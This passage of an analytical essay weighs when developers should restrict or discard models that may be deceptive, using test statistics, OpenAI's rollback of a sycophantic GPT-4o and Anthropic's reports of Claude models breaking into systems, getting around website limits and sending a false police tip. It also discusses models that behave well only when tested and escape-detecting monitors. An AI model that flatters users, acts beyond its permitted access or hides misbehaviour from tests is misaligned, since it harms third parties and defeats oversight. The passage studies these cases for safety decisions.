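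All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Testers often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that behaves well on one version will probably behave well on the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the developer would need about 3,100 clean trials instead of 915. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation. The correction does not account for a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them.

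What a developer counts as a trial also matters. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts from its older Claude 2 model and reported that the model gave a response judged harmful for 4 of the prompts. This does not show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, even though responses are what users receive.

Public test collections are far too small for the strictest requirements. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A model with a harm rate of 0.01% would get through all of them without a failure 81% of the time, though a model with a harm rate of 1% would almost never do so.

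More skilled testing could reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a team of testers can make 90% of unsafe models misbehave, but only 10% of acceptable ones. Three separate failed attempts would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe more than a hundredfold. Each attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts the team tries, because the team adapts each prompt to the last response. But to measure the 90% figure, the developer must first try the method on models known to be unsafe, and reliable examples of deceptive models are scarce.

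A very large search can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in August, in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other case as severe. This result is good evidence that such break-ins were rare, but much weaker evidence about deception, which need not involve the internet. A reviewer from the same family of models might also overlook the same things.

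### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its ChatGPT service, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked useful separately. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

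Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good. The company released the model based on these results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

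The user trial was less independent than it seemed, because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing users. Their approval was therefore a poor check on whether it pleased them too much. The testers' impressions came from another source and deserved more weight. If 5% of updates are bad and testers are three times as likely to feel uneasy about a bad update as about a good one, their unease justifies a delay whenever a bad release would do more than about six times as much harm as a delay.

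OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full reversal took about 24 hours. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost, but it did not have to train a replacement, and it already knew from ordinary use how the old version behaved. When a replacement is this easy to restore and this well understood, even modest suspicion justifies withdrawing a model. The decision is much harder for a developer that would have to train a replacement.

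Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgements and user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early. In the theory's terms, OpenAI made its release threshold stricter and added evidence that its earlier checks had lacked.

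Anyone who read the sycophantic model's answers could see the flattery, and users complained about it within days. The case shows how quickly a company can act when a fault is obvious and the previous version is still available, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if an internal test suggested that a well-behaved model was deceptive.

### Restricting a model without discarding it

Anthropic took a middle course in October 2026, keeping its models but suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Southern (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent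 a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal.

After a similar problem, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already stopped providing internet access by default in its security tests. In an earlier exercise, it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and switched off some of the model's usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

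A restriction can be the best choice over a wide range of suspicion. Let *p* be the probability that a model is misaligned and H the harm it would do without restrictions. Let D be the cost of replacing it with a safe model, K the cost of restricting it, and *e* the share of the harm that the restriction would prevent. The expected costs are then

- keeping the model: pH
- restricting it: K + p(1 − e)H
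- discarding it: D.

Restriction is therefore better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds K/(eH), and discarding is better than restriction when *p* exceeds (D − K)/[(1 − e)H].

Suppose the harm would be 100, the loss from replacing the model 10, and the loss from restricting it 0.5. A developer that can only keep or discard the model should discard it once the probability that it is deceptive reaches 10%. The table shows how the option of restricting the model changes that threshold.

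| Share of harm prevented | Restrict when the probability exceeds | Discard when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 19% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 12% |

If a restriction works well, the developer can act on much weaker suspicion and still keep most of the models it would otherwise have discarded. But a developer that overestimates how well the restriction works may keep a model it should discard. For example, if the probability that a model is deceptive is 30%, restricting it is the right choice if that prevents 80% of the harm, but discarding it is better if restriction would prevent only 20%.

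Suspending internet access has limits of this kind. The suspension covered evaluations, but some of the unintended actions had happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for ordinary work. Tests without internet access may also be less like real use, which would make them easier for a model to recognise. The restriction therefore reduces the harm a test can do but may also reduce what the developer learns from it.

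A developer can also apply a threshold to single actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm wastes only one task, so the developer can act on much weaker evidence than it would need to discard a model. An alert also gives investigators a specific action to examine.

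### What evidence would justify a discard

So far, developers have mostly responded to behaviour that people could see. Users saw GPT-4o's flattery, and the intrusions and false forms left records on other people's systems. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that this will continue. It considers a case in which a probe fires suspiciously, or another method reads deceptive reasoning from a model's internal activity, but nobody can point to anything harmful the model has done. The author doubts that this evidence would persuade a company to take an expensive step such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had strong scientific support.

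The argument seems right about how companies are likely to behave, but it conflicts with the theory of the best threshold. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should discard a model that has only a 2% chance of being misaligned. Such a model is almost certainly honest, so there will usually be no serious misbehaviour to find. A company that requires evidence of serious misbehaviour before discarding a model is therefore using a far more lenient threshold, whatever it says about the stakes. It will keep using deceptive models that behave well whenever they are observed.

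People can also dispute what a model's behaviour shows about its intentions. In the four security incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks what it takes to be a simulated company may not intend any harm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the critic Nathan Calvin's objections to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. The evidence led the company to raise its estimate of the risk, but not to stop using its models.

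Redwood Research thinks internal evidence could help in such disputes by showing whether a model acted from a mistake or from a harmful aim. Probes could also help investigators find situations where a model misbehaves openly. Redwood warns against searching too hard, since enough pressure may make any model look misaligned. Kaur's arithmetic supports the warning. If a method can make 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones misbehave, then misbehavior under that method multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by only 1.06. If the method works on just 10% of acceptable models, misbehavior multiplies those odds by nine.

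Internal evidence may be enough for decisions less disruptive than withdrawal. Employees who believed the evidence could watch a model more closely or give it less sensitive work, even if they could not convince the company to withdraw it. The formula for restrictions supports this, because an effective restriction that causes little disruption is worthwhile even when the probability that the model is deceptive is below 1%.

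Redwood Research suggests that a company could also commit itself in advance, perhaps even through a binding contract, so that a suspicious internal reading triggers a response it would not otherwise get. This commitment would need to be well enforced, and the company would have to choose the threshold before it knew which model, and how much revenue, was at stake. But Anthropic has recently moved towards more discretion. Calvin criticised the company for dropping a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other safety measures that had been costly for the company, including delaying a Mythos model.

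Flexibility is valuable when the tests are as uncertain as METR found them to be, because a fixed rule based on a poor test could force a company to discard many honest models. A commitment to restrict and investigate a model after a suspicious test result would be easier to defend than a commitment to discard it, because a false alarm would do much less harm. It would also give the company time to look for the behavioural evidence that discarding the model seems to require.
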